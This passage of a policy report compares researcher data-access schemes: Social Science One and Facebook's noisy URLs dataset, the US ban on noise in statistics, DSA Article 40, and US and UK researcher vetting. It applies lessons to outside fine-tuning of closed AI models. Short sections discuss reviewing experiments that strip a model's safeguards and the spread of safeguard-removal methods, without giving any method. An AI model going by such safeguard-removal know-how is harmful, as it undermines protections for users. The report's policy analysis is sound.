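The critics' argument is strong for reactions that anyone could already see on a public post, but weaker for views and clicks. Whether a particular person read a linked page can be private even when the link is public, and exact counts for small groups would allow the same kind of subtraction as the restaurant payrolls. Messing argues that the design gives a rigorous guarantee while preserving more of the underlying information. Protecting every user's whole history would have required still more noise.

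Before the full dataset came out, Social Science One said that researchers could learn about general patterns despite the noise. It warned, however, that without special methods the noise could weaken or exaggerate an effect, or even reverse its direction. Meta gives the same warning and recommends a method developed by Georgina Evans and Gary King, a co-founder of Social Science One. The method corrects for the noise using Facebook's published figures for how much it added.

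A simple case shows how such a correction works. Suppose a researcher uses the number of views to predict the number of shares. Random errors in the views make the relationship look weaker than it is. On average, the estimated slope shrinks to this fraction of its true value:

V / (V + σ²)

Here V is the variance of the true view counts and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the true counts have a standard deviation of 2,228, the same as the noise, the fraction is one half and the researcher can correct her estimate by doubling it. If their standard deviation is only 200, the fraction is about 0.008, and she has to multiply her estimate by about 125, which also multiplies its uncertainty. With billions of rows, the answer may still be precise enough to use. But no correction can recover the true count for one link in one small group, so the complaint about disinformation research still applies.

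### The US ban on noise

The dispute over noise has since spread to official statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to their statistical products. The agencies must instead publish less detail, for example by rounding numbers or combining groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

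The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about the accuracy and trustworthiness of its statistics. The ban on noise also covers synthetic data and swapping records between places. Outside researchers at the data centers may still use noise in their reports if they state that their views are their own. This exception matters for local studies because, under the 2023 handbook, the Bureau generally requires noise or another approved method for areas with fewer people than the least populous state, and only about 100 counties are large enough to be exempt.

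Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the trade-off between privacy and accuracy remains when an agency loses one of its tools. The Association of Public Data Users similarly predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026). The Census Bureau acknowledges that its remaining methods can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups. For example, if a county has two restaurants, the Bureau can combine the county's figure with a neighbouring county's or leave it blank, but it can no longer publish the figure with noise added.

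### What would a reviewer check after a training experiment?

A researcher who fine-tunes a closed model might want to publish a score, some of the model's answers or the training method, or share the trained model itself. The census rules deal with facts about people and firms, so they would not cover a result that is dangerous for another reason.

Scores, such as how often Betley and colleagues' model gave harmful answers, are the easiest results to check. A company could agree in advance on a list of tests whose results researchers may publish, and a reviewer would only need to confirm that a score came from one of them. For more worrying tests, researchers could report only the direction of an effect, following the Bureau's practice. Someone might still learn from the direction that a dangerous capability is worth looking for.

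Reviewing the model's answers takes more judgement. A reviewer could limit how many answers a researcher publishes, which would also make it harder for others to train a copy of the model on them. But a reviewer can't use a minimum count to tell an offensive sentence from accurate instructions for making a weapon. Software could search for forbidden subjects, but someone who understands the subject would still have to read the doubtful cases.

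A trained model would not fit the Bureau's limits. If each weight counted as an estimate, a model with a billion weights would contain 200,000 times as many estimates as the Bureau allows without review by the Board. A reviewer also could not learn what the model can do by reading its weights. Someone would have to test it, and tests can miss abilities nobody thought to look for. Keeping the model on the company's machines avoids releasing the weights, but the company still has to decide who may use it.

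A published method might cause the most trouble. When the Bureau releases a program, it ideally wants one that the researcher could have written without seeing the confidential data. A method for removing a model's safeguards could easily meet that standard, and other people could then try it on models whose weights are public. To judge the risk, a reviewer would need to know how well the method works on other models and how much of it is already public. If the reviewer works for the company whose safeguards failed, the company could also use the review to hold back an embarrassing result.

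## What happened when Facebook agreed to share data voluntarily?

Facebook agreed to share data with academics in April 2018, during a scandal that an academic had helped to cause. He had broken his agreement with Facebook by selling users' personal information to a company. Cambridge Analytica, a British firm, used such information to sell voter profiles to political candidates. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, visited Facebook's headquarters in March 2018, just after the story broke, according to Stanford Law School.

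King recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, phoned him within days and asked him to study the company's impact on the election. Zuckerberg was reluctant to give King both all the data he needed and the freedom to publish without approval, according to an interview quoted in Political Data Science (2020), a blog by the political scientist Simon Hegelich. King told The Harvard Crimson that he turned down Facebook's first proposal because he was an independent academic. He and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, offered the company their two-part design instead.

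### A commission inside the company

Under the project's design, a commission of senior academics had inside access, and the researchers it selected were free to publish. Facebook and the foundations that funded the project chose King and Persily as co-chairs, and they appointed the other members. More than 80 academics advised the project. According to Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ*, only those who signed the strictest of three confidentiality agreements could see Facebook's proprietary information, and they could not apply for grants.

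The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, organised peer review of the proposals. The commission made the final choice because it knew which topics would involve trade secrets or lawsuits. Facebook paid its own staff and computing costs but gave the researchers no money. The foundations, which had different political leanings, pooled their grants so that none could fund a particular study.

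According to Social Science One's *Our Facebook Partnership*, Facebook could reject only proposals and publications that broke the law or endangered users' privacy. But its lawyers also decided what data privacy law allowed the company to release, so the commission could choose the most useful dataset and then wait indefinitely for the lawyers to agree.

The commission could put pressure on Facebook mainly through publicity. King and Persily wrote that if Facebook withheld information the commission needed, the commission had to report this to the public without asking the company's permission.

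Hegelich, whose team at the Technical University of Munich took part in the project, doubted that such a commission could be independent. Scientific bodies usually choose their leaders through open competition or election, while Facebook had helped pick these two and nobody could vote them out. He also pointed out that King had co-founded Crimson Hexagon, an analytics company that depended on Facebook for data. Facebook suspended the company's access in 2018 and restored it weeks later. Hegelich called this a conflict of interest but did not claim it had affected King's work.

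### From the announcement to the first grants

Facebook announced the project on 9 April 2018. Schrage and Ginsberg (2018), writing for the company in *Facebook Launches New Initiative to Help Scholars Assess Social Media’s Impact*, promised that it would have no right to review or approve findings. They said the research would be "entirely forward looking", starting with upcoming elections in countries such as Brazil and India. This excluded the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum, which had created most of the demand for research. Zuckerberg told Congress that month that he hoped for "the first results" by the end of the year (Alba, 2019, *Ahead of 2020, Facebook falls short on plan to share data*).

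In July the commission took the name Social Science One and invited researchers to apply for the first dataset. According to Social Science One's *Public Launch*, the dataset would contain about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data on almost all the public links that Facebook users worldwide had clicked on, including when the links were clicked and by what types of people. Researchers could only apply for the data, because Facebook had not yet prepared it. But the organisers announced that the dataset "is Available for Academic Research", and some reporters believed them. Axios, for example, ran the headline *Facebook gives researchers massive data set to study misinformation* (2018).

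Six months later, the co-chairs reported in *Update from Gary King and Nate Persily* that Facebook could not yet deliver what it had promised. They set out a plan to release the data in two stages. Researchers would first get a "light" version with information about each link, such as whether fact-checkers had examined it, but nothing about who had seen it. The full version would follow in the summer of 2019. In the meantime, researchers could practise on an artificial dataset with the same structure. They could also use Facebook's archive of political ads and CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts.

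The first grants came in April 2019, a year after the announcement. Schrage and Nayak report in *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy* that they went to more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions in 11 countries. The researchers could use CrowdTangle and the advertising archive immediately, but had to wait for data on links at least until a training session in June. The same month, King and Persily finished negotiating the contract that each researcher's university would have to sign.

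### The funders' deadline

BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Said It Would Give Detailed Data To Academics. They’re Still Waiting* reported that by August 2019 many of the teams were still waiting for data, including groups that planned to study the 2018 Italian election and disinformation in Germany. A Facebook spokesperson told the reporter that the company would never deliver some of the data it had promised, because of privacy, security and regulation.

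On 27 August the eight foundations recommended closing the project unless Facebook delivered the full dataset by 30 September. They wrote, in a letter quoted in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019), that the 83 researchers selected so far had only part of the data they had been told to expect, which made the approved research impossible for some of them. Facebook could not say when the rest would come. The council stopped reviewing new proposals but promised to pay existing grants in full, whether or not the data arrived.

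Facebook and Social Science One replied the same day. They thanked the foundations for their support during what they called a "planned one year term" and said they would continue. Researchers without grants could still apply for data.

On 18 September, twelve days before the deadline, Social Science One announced a dataset of about 32 million links. For each link, it gave the number of public shares, the number of users who had flagged it as false news, and the country where people shared it most. The dataset still had no figures on who had seen or clicked on a link. The file took up 7 gigabytes, according to Poynter (2019). The deadline may have sped up the release, but Facebook had been working on a light version since at least January and had already given researchers an earlier edition.

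Even so, the Hewlett Foundation announced on 1 October that it and the other funders would not extend their support, and the original project wound down at the end of the year.

In December, King, Persily and Social Science One's European advisory committee called the situation "untenable" and wrote that the light dataset had very little scientific value. They asked Facebook, Google and Twitter to publish formal legal analyses of any law the companies claimed prevented them from sharing data. They also asked governments to issue guidance and to support secure places where researchers could analyse sensitive records, as already happens with health data. They gave the companies and governments until the middle of 2020.

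### What Facebook promised and what came

Facebook released the fuller dataset in February 2020, about 22 months after announcing the project.

| | Promised, July 2018 | Interim release, September 2019 | Fuller release, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Almost all public links that users had clicked on | About 32 million, each shared publicly more than 100 times | About 38 million, each shared publicly more than 100 times |
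| Who saw or clicked on them | Yes, by type of person | No | Yes, by type of person, with noise added |
| Period | Not stated in the launch announcement | January 2017 to February 2019 | January 2017 to July 2019 |
| Size | About a petabyte | 544 million values | More than 10 trillion values |

According to Social Science One, the February release was the first time an internet company had given academics figures on who saw which links. Those figures also filled the worst gap in the interim version, since researchers studying misinformation need to know whether anyone saw the false stories.

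But the dataset fell short of what was promised in ways that mattered for the project's subject. Hegelich pointed out that the data began two months after the 2016 US election and missed the Brexit campaign. Facebook used a single threshold of 100 public shares for every country, which left out links that might have been important in smaller countries. The organisers had expected this to be the first of many datasets, but in their December statement, seventeen months after the call for proposals, they expressed doubt that others would follow.

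### Why it took so long

King and Persily had expected about two months of work. They thought the legal and political questions were settled and that they only had to choose, prepare and document the data. Instead they spent most of the next 20 months negotiating.

Privacy law was the largest obstacle. Facebook had to comply with the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation and with a settlement it had reached with the US Federal Trade Commission. According to Social Science One, the company sometimes argued that these rules kept researchers from analysing even de-identified or aggregated data about individuals. King and Persily disagreed, citing guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority. But they conceded that they would not have to pay if a court ruled against their view, whereas Facebook had just been fined $5 billion. Facebook's lawyers had a strong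 incentive to choose the strictest reading, because the company alone would be liable for a mistake and most of the benefit of the research would go to others.

Facebook also lacked the means to share data safely. It had to build a secure portal, a way to remove identifying information, and tools for adding noise and limiting how many questions a researcher could ask. Facebook said it spent more than $11 million on the project and had more than 20 full-time staff working on it, according to Political Data Science.

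Facebook's departments also disagreed with one another. King and Persily reported that the legal, privacy and security teams, among others, all had to approve each important step, and that many decisions also needed approval from several senior executives. Zuckerberg could commit the company before Congress, but any of these teams could still delay the project.

One source told BuzzFeed News that Facebook was giving out less data because it feared what researchers might find. Hegelich thought the company's best strategy was to appear cooperative while making unwelcome results unlikely. He argued that privacy could not be the real obstacle, since Facebook still let private companies collect similar data through its API. But Joshua Tucker, a New York University researcher who was waiting for the data, told BuzzFeed News that he did not think Facebook was "stalling for the sake of stalling".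 According to Stanford Law School, Persily called academics "deeply frustrated" but said the company's privacy objections were not frivolous.

The money and staff make it hard to believe that Facebook never meant to deliver. King's explanation, in Times Higher Education, was that Facebook had unintentionally promised too much. But a company can want a research program and still be slowest to release the data that could hurt it most, and nobody outside Facebook could tell whether that had happened. The legal analyses the organisers asked for in December would have helped, because other lawyers could have checked them.

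When the co-chairs announced the first delay, they acknowledged their duty to tell the public if Facebook broke its promises, for example by hiding embarrassing data, but wrote that they did not believe this was the issue. They were open about what was missing but declined to call it a breach, and Hegelich was still demanding that they do so in March 2020. That was difficult in their position because an accusation of bad faith might have ended the only access anyone had, and they would have needed to prove a motive.

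### What researchers got from it

The project did produce research. Before the interim release, a team used an early version of the link data to study coordinated sharing ahead of the 2019 European elections in Italy, according to Poynter. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* reported that by 2021 researchers had used Facebook's data in numerous studies of false and misleading information, but that about half of Facebook's US users were missing from the data.

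A professor named Howard told Times Higher Education that his team had stayed out of the project because of its terms. He did not see why researchers who had already passed a major public funder's peer review and ethics checks also needed Social Science One's approval. Hegelich wrote that Social Science One had asked the teams not to publish anything or talk to the media until a journal had decided on a coordinated set of papers, and that nearly all of them agreed. If so, the freedom to publish without Facebook's approval did not protect researchers from delays imposed by Social Science One.

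For the 2020 US election, Facebook tried a different arrangement, in which its own researchers worked directly with outside academics. Tucker and Talia Stroud, two professors who chaired Social Science One committees, led the work. Facebook (2020) described the study as building on the 2018 initiative. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

Social Science One survived on a smaller scale. Persily left in October 2020, and Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science took the organisation in, with a small endowment. King negotiated more specific agreements with Facebook about future data and computing tools, but warned followers that they would "have to see what happens in practice". The organisation's blog, which had carried its progress reports, has no posts after October 2020.

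The dataset kept growing for a while. By April 2023 it covered about 57 million links, and more than 90 universities had signed the contract, according to Social Science One's *Request for Proposals*. By then the program offered data but no grants, and Facebook refused to negotiate the contract unless a clause was illegal where the researcher worked. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue*, last updated in November 2025, still directs applicants to Social Science One, but the data stop in October 2022, so anyone studying a more recent election needs another source.

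A reorganisation at Harvard has also affected the Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which houses the program. In the institute's *From the Directors* (2026), King and the institute's executive director wrote that the reorganisation had eliminated or significantly changed the jobs of many of their staff. They expect all of the institute's work to continue and do not mention Social Science One.

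### Lessons for an agreement on training access

Facebook got much of the benefit of its promise at the start. Zuckerberg could tell Congress about the project in April 2018, but the researchers had to wait until February 2020 for the data. An AI company that announced a training access program would also get much of the benefit before researchers got access. Before inviting applications, it should have a working system, a contract that universities will sign and a written opinion from its lawyers on which experiments they will allow. Funders could insist that one pilot team train a model and publish a result before anyone else applies. A similar pilot at Facebook would have kept most of the 83 researchers from planning their work around a dataset that did not exist.

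The technical delay might be shorter for AI. A company that already sells fine-tuning has much of the system it would need, and could open it to researchers quickly. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, so it will soon lose that advantage. Letting researchers run their own training code would probably require new infrastructure, as Facebook's project did. The internal disagreements could be just as bad, because security staff, lawyers and the teams responsible for preventing misuse would each have reasons to object.

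A detailed promise is useful even if the company breaks it, because outsiders can see what is missing. Social Science One had publicly described the July 2018 dataset, so anyone could see that the interim version lacked figures on who saw each link. A promise of "research access" to a model would be much harder to check than one that specified the model, training methods, number of training runs and starting date.

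Because the foundations paid the researchers, Facebook could not use funding to influence them, but the foundations had little influence over Facebook. When the foundations left, the researchers lost future grants, while Facebook lost only the credibility that the foundations' names had given the project. Philanthropists who paid for studies of a closed AI model would also have little influence over the company unless it wanted something else from them.

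King thought fear of regulation would keep the platforms cooperative. He told BuzzFeed News that the platforms understood they might not be able to go on profiting from their data unless they also used it for the public good. By February 2020, he and Persily no longer wanted to rely on that fear. They called on the European Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to protect companies that share data for research, and even to require companies to share it.

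## How does Article 40 of the Digital Services Act work, and has it delivered data?

In October 2022 the European Union adopted the kind of legal duty that King and Persily had asked for. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act covers public data, which researchers request from the company, and Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which a regulator must request for them. Researchers could first apply for non-public data in late October 2025, and regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026.

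### Public and non-public data

Researchers need a right to public data because they have to collect thousands of posts, not read them one at a time. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). Article 40(12) obliges companies to offer this kind of access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

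Non-public data can reveal much more than public data. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) mentions exposure logs, which record what users saw, and records of content moderation. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025) also lists users' networks of contacts, the data behind personalised recommendations, advertising prices and the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries different versions of a feature on different users. A researcher could use exposure logs to follow what individuals saw over time, whereas Facebook's URLs dataset contained only noisy counts for groups.

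Ireland's media regulator sets out the two procedures in Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Where researchers apply | The company | A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator |
| Who decides | The company | The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days, which the coordinator can extend |
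| If the company objects | Researchers can complain to a coordinator or the Commission, which looks for systematic breaches but does not rule on single cases | The company has to ask the coordinator to change the demand |

Companies and researchers still dispute which data count as public, as Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a keynote summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). The dispute matters because researchers have to use the slower route to request data that a company classifies as non-public.

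### How an application becomes a demand

The DSA left the procedure for accessing non-public data to a delegated act, which is detailed rules that the Commission writes under powers the law gives it. Suppose a psychologist at a university in Vienna wants to know whether a video app recommends extreme dieting videos to teenage girls. She can see from public posts that the videos exist, but not who watched them or why the app recommended them. The app's company has its EU base in Dublin.

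She applies through the Commission's online portal. To compare two apps, she has to file two applications. She can send each one to the coordinator in Austria, where she works, or to the one in Ireland, where the company is. If she chose Austria, the coordinator there would write an initial assessment and forward everything to the Irish coordinator in Dublin, who would decide. Irish law treats a forwarded application as an application to the Irish regulator (Law Reform Commission, *Broadcasting Act 2009*, 2009).

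The home coordinator therefore has less power than an applicant might expect. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied through the Dutch coordinator and assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply, but learned that the Dutch assessment was only an opinion and that the whole procedure ran under Irish law (*If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). The psychologist would also have to translate her German documents, because the Irish regulator reads applications only in English or Irish.

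Within 80 working days (about 16 weeks) of the day she applies, the Irish coordinator must either send the company a "reasoned request", which is the legal demand for data, or tell her why it will not. It may consult data protection authorities and independent experts before deciding. It can extend the deadline if it explains the delay and sets a new date, and the delegated act does not limit the length of the extension.

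The reasoned request states when access begins and ends and how the psychologist will get the data. The coordinator chooses the method after considering her proposal and the company's suggestions, neither of which is binding. The company might send her files over a secure connection. For teenagers' viewing records, the coordinator would more likely insist on a secure enclave, which the company or a third party could run. The operator would have to keep logs, restrict her to the data in the request and give her enough computing power for the study.

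The company cannot add its own rules on deleting data or forbid standard software unless the request includes those restrictions. It must also supply the codebooks and other documents the researcher needs to understand the data. At the research data centers, by contrast, the Census Bureau both looks after the data and sets the conditions.

Her access ends on the date in the request. If she needs more time, she has to apply again, and a colleague who joins the team later also needs a new application. The regulator can also end access early if it decides that she no longer meets the conditions, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

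### Which research qualifies

Coordinators vet the researchers, including their affiliation, independence and data security, but they also have to judge the project. It must help to detect or understand a systemic risk in the EU, or assess what a company has done to reduce one. The DSA groups these risks under four headings:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
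- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being

The psychologist's study fits easily under the last heading. A study of what makes a video popular probably would not qualify unless she could connect it to one of these harms. A study has to concern risks in the EU, but the researcher can work anywhere, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

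Article 40 requires a researcher to show that her project concerns a harm the company's service may cause, whereas the Census Bureau requires an economist to show that her project will help the Bureau. The studies a platform would least like to support are therefore the most likely to qualify under Article 40. Although the categories are broad, Matheson describes the question of whether a project contributes to understanding systemic risk as inherently complex, and expects the courts to develop case law on Article 40(4) quickly.

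The data must also be necessary for the research and proportionate to it. If the psychologist could get similar data elsewhere, she would have to explain why they were not good enough, for example because they were unreliable or in a format she could not use. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to check first whether public data would meet their needs. Proportionality concerns how much she asks for. She could probably justify three months of viewing records for a sample of Austrian teenagers, but would struggle to justify every European user's full viewing history or the teenagers' private messages.

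### Asking for data nobody outside has seen

To show that she needs particular data, the psychologist has to know what the company records. She might ask for the number of seconds each girl spent on each video, when the company stores only whether the girl finished it. Weller said that researchers have to imagine what form the non-public data might take, and that this is even harder for search engines than for social media.

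To solve this, the delegated act requires each company to publish a catalogue of the data that researchers may request, with a description of how the data are organised. Applicants can also request data outside the catalogue, and they have to name specific fields only "where possible". But the company writes its own catalogue, which need not be complete and may reuse documents it wrote for advertisers or app developers. According to Weller, the catalogues were still underdeveloped and highly superficial in September 2026. GESIS was about to launch a website to monitor them.

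Successful applications should eventually help too. Coordinators must publish an overview of every reasoned request, including the data and the access method, so later applicants could copy what worked once a coordinator approves the first request.

If the psychologist opens the files and finds that she asked for the wrong measure, she may have to start again with another application. The company can ask the coordinator to change a request after receiving it, but Coimisiún na Meán says the rules provide no express procedure for changing one in any other case. Letting researchers correct their requests for a short period after they first see the data would fix much of this problem without giving them more data than their question requires.

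### When the company objects

The company has 15 days after receiving a reasoned request to ask for an amendment. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

If the company says it cannot supply the viewing records, perhaps because they don't exist or because encryption prevents it from reading them, the coordinator checks whether it has proved this and whether the problem is permanent. If the company says the records would expose how its recommendation system works, the coordinator considers how likely and serious the harm would be, and how far the chosen access method already prevents it. The coordinator could then move the study into a secure enclave or require stricter confidentiality.

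The European Commission writes in the delegated act's recitals that commercial considerations are a reason to change how a company provides access, not an automatic reason to refuse it. The recitals introduce the act and guide how courts and regulators read its binding articles. A company could still argue that no access method would protect a particular secret.

If the company disagrees with the coordinator's decision on its amendment, it has five working days to request mediation, which it must pay for in full. The coordinator can decline. If it agrees, they have 20 working days from the company's request to choose a mediator and start, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. The coordinator may invite the psychologist to join. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

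Mediation can therefore add as many as 65 working days to the 80 for the first decision. The total of 145 working days, or 29 weeks, excludes the time for the amendment itself and any extension.

Article 40 prevents a company from refusing on its own authority, but the company can go to court at any point. According to Matheson, a company that objects to giving a researcher any data may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law as soon as it gets the reasoned request.

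Coordinators vet researchers and issue the data requests, but if a company ignores a request, the Commission is ultimately responsible for enforcing it, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission has already fined X in a case that included access to public data.

### Why Ireland decides most cases

The coordinator in the country where a company has its EU base makes the final decision, and many of the largest technology companies are based in Ireland. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the rules covered in September 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act*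 (2026).

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, expected many applications and encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own country's coordinator. This spreads the early work across more countries, but Coimisiún na Meán must still do the full assessment. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that national authorities have limited resources and every poorly prepared application lengthens the queue.

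A single regulator that decides requests for most of the big platforms can build up expertise and treat similar requests alike. But if that regulator were slow or very cautious, it would hold up research across the EU, and applicants could not take their requests to a faster one.

### The record so far

Article 40(4) became usable 20 months late. It should have applied from 17 February 2024, and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and advocacy group, filed a request that day about chatbots and the upcoming European elections. But the Commission did not adopt the delegated act until July 2025, and the act took effect on 29 October.

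AlgorithmWatch applied again that week. According to its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, it wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read the AI summary at the top of the page. AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only a request to the German coordinator, though at least one commentator has since said the group has vetted access.

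By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, most of them for data from social media platforms. The European Commission reported that the coordinators were still assessing them, although the Irish regulator had refused Goanta and Iamnitchi's application in February. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, said no researcher had yet obtained access but the process was improving.

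On 16 September, Weller said that coordinators had still not approved any application under Article 40(4). The standard 80 working days had run out for all 49 applications, even allowing for a few public holidays. Unless the applicants had withdrawn, coordinators must have refused their applications, extended the deadline or treated them as incomplete. Weller also said that few researchers had succeeded under Article 40 as a whole. Those who had must have received public data, since nobody had succeeded under Article 40(4).

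There is little sign of a sudden change since then. Slovenia's communications regulator scheduled an event for 2 December 2026, more than a year after the route opened, to present the possibilities for data access to researchers (Hunsky, 2026, in *AKOS*).

Some of the delay came from inexperience on all sides. The first researchers applied before regulators had published much guidance, and Coimisiún na Meán's guidance for applicants appeared only in February 2026, when the earliest decisions were due. Goanta and Iamnitchi now think they applied too soon. They had written their application like a bid for research funding, then learned that a regulator needs enough evidence to defend its decision in court. Weller said that coordinators examine applications very closely and go back and forth with researchers several times before they consider approval.

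The caution is understandable, since a company's lawyers may search the first approval for mistakes. But the companies' formal right to object cannot have caused the delay up to September, because there had been no approvals and so no demands to object to. For the same reason, the limits on amendments and mediation have not yet been tested against a determined company.

Facebook took about 22 months to release its fuller dataset after announcing Social Science One. Article 40(4) had produced no data by September 2026, 31 months after it should have applied. A researcher who needed non-public data would have got more from Facebook, even though it broke its promise, than from the legal right in its first year. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because Facebook prepared one dataset for everybody and added noise to it, while coordinators have to decide on each project separately and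 the data they handle are often more sensitive.

### Could a regulator demand training access?

Article 40 covers data that a company holds and doesn't give researchers permission to change a model. But a similar law could let a regulator order an AI company to accept a fine-tuning experiment, so the company could no longer choose which researchers scrutinize it. The rule on commercial interests would also work well for AI companies. If a company feared that researchers would learn its training methods, the regulator could require the researchers to work on the company's machines instead of cancelling the study.

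The first ground for an amendment would need rewriting for AI companies. Under Article 40, a platform can object that the data do not exist, but it usually has its viewing records already. An AI company may have no system that lets outsiders train its model safely. If it could object on that basis, it could avoid the duty by never building a fine-tuning service, or by closing the one it had. The law would have to state what the company must build, and perhaps who pays for it.

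The security ground would be even harder to judge. Many useful experiments test whether training can remove a model's safeguards, so a company could describe almost any of them as a security risk, and sometimes it would be right. The coordinators' test would be a reasonable start. They consider whether the company has supported its claim, how likely and serious the harm is, and how much the access method reduces it. Judging this for a model takes technical knowledge that a media regulator may not have. The delegated act lets coordinators consult experts with no ties to either side, but many of the people who know most about a model work for the company that made it.

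Legislators could avoid some of the EU's delays by publishing guidance and an example of a successful application before the right of access takes effect. Researchers would also need a quick way to change an approved plan when a result surprises them. The company should have to keep the model available while the regulator decides, because 29 weeks is long enough for the company to retire the model they applied to study.

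## Who is let in, and what do they bind themselves to?

Before a researcher gets access, officials can check who she is, who employs her and what she plans to do. The US data centers investigate the person most closely. Regulators applying the DSA ask more about her employer and her plans, and they repeat the checks for every application. In the UK, a researcher qualifies once and then needs approval only for each new project.

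### Special Sworn Status

Outside researchers at a US data center work as temporary Census Bureau staff with Special Sworn Status. The restaurant economist applies for this status once the Bureau has approved her project. According to the Census Bureau, she provides fingerprints, completes online training and lists her past homes, foreign travel, education, jobs and references. The Bureau reviews this information, and then the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, interviews her in person and completes the background investigation.

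She also needs a post at a US institution and must have lived in the country for at least 36 of the past 60 months. The same rules apply to citizens and foreigners, so a French economist who has settled in Chicago can qualify while some Americans cannot. An American who returns after two years in London qualifies at once, because she spent the other three years at home. If she stays away for three years, she has to wait three more after she returns, because only then will she have spent 36 of the past 60 months at home.

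Sworn researchers may never work on their projects from overseas. If the economist spends three months or more working abroad, even for her American university, the Bureau suspends her status and she has to reapply when she returns.

Before starting, a researcher swears not to disclose confidential information "either during or after appointment". The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of $250,000, or both. The law reproduced in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13* still lists a fine of $5,000, but the form that researchers sign also cites the federal sentencing provisions in Title 18, which raise the maximum.

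A sworn researcher could also face a civil claim. According to ARDC, one of the research data centers, taxpayers can sue for up to $1,000 for each unauthorised disclosure, or for actual and punitive damages. The Bureau insures itself against its employees' negligence, but sworn researchers do not count as employees for this purpose.

The economist renews her sworn status every year by repeating training on confidentiality and computer security. Everyone also trains in handling tax data, even if their project uses none, because they might accidentally see some in the room. The Census Bureau asks doctoral students to name their main advisor as co-leader of the project and recommends that the advisor also apply for sworn status.

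### The seven conditions of Article 40(8)

To become a "vetted researcher" under the DSA, the psychologist in Vienna has to meet seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán sets out for applicants:

1. She is affiliated with a research organisation.
2. She is independent of commercial interests.
3. She discloses who funds the research.
4. She can keep the data secure and confidential, and describes how she will do so.
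5. The data and the period of access are necessary for the research and proportionate to it.
6. The research serves to study systemic risks in the EU or what companies do to reduce them.
7. She commits to publishing her results free of charge within a reasonable time.

ANCOM, Romania's regulator, explains in *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40* that the term "research organisation" can include universities and also civil society groups that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission. But a company with decisive influence over the organisation may not get preferential access to its results.

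Researchers have to disclose their funding, but disclosing a commercial interest is not enough. If the video app also paid the psychologist as a consultant, telling the regulator about the payments would not satisfy the second condition, because she would still have to show that she was independent.

Her status covers only the study in her application, so she would have to apply again to use the same viewing records for a second study. She also cannot show the records to the reviewers of her paper. A coordinator must let her respond before ending her access early.

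### Status that lasts across projects

Under the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, researchers, projects and secure computing environments each need accreditation, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*. Researchers qualify once, but each project goes to three members of an accreditation panel, at least one of them independent. The public body that owns the data must also agree to its use.

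The UK Statistics Authority's *Consultation Regarding Proposed Changes to Research Accreditation Criteria*, which ran until 23 October 2026, proposes revising the current criteria, which Parliament approved in 2018. Researchers would need either a degree that includes training in research methods or two years' experience of applied research. They would also have to take a course on handling data safely, sign a declaration and agree to appear on a public register. Accreditation would last five years by default, and researchers could appeal if the Authority refused or withdrew it. Those with less experience could get provisional accreditation if a fully accredited researcher supervised and took responsibility for their work.

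The proposed criteria also let reviewers gain accreditation and examine the data before a paper is published. Challenging official statistics counts as a valid purpose for a project, so a critic would not have to claim that her study helps the statisticians.

More than 6,000 people hold UK accreditation, and about 1,900 of them are working on some 800 projects at any one time, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025). The rest can join a new project without proving their qualifications again. Other services can rely on the same check, and Scotland's Researcher Access Service has required applicants to have ONS accreditation since 30 October 2025, according to *Researcher approvals and training*.

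| | US data centers | DSA, non-public data | UK scheme, with proposed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
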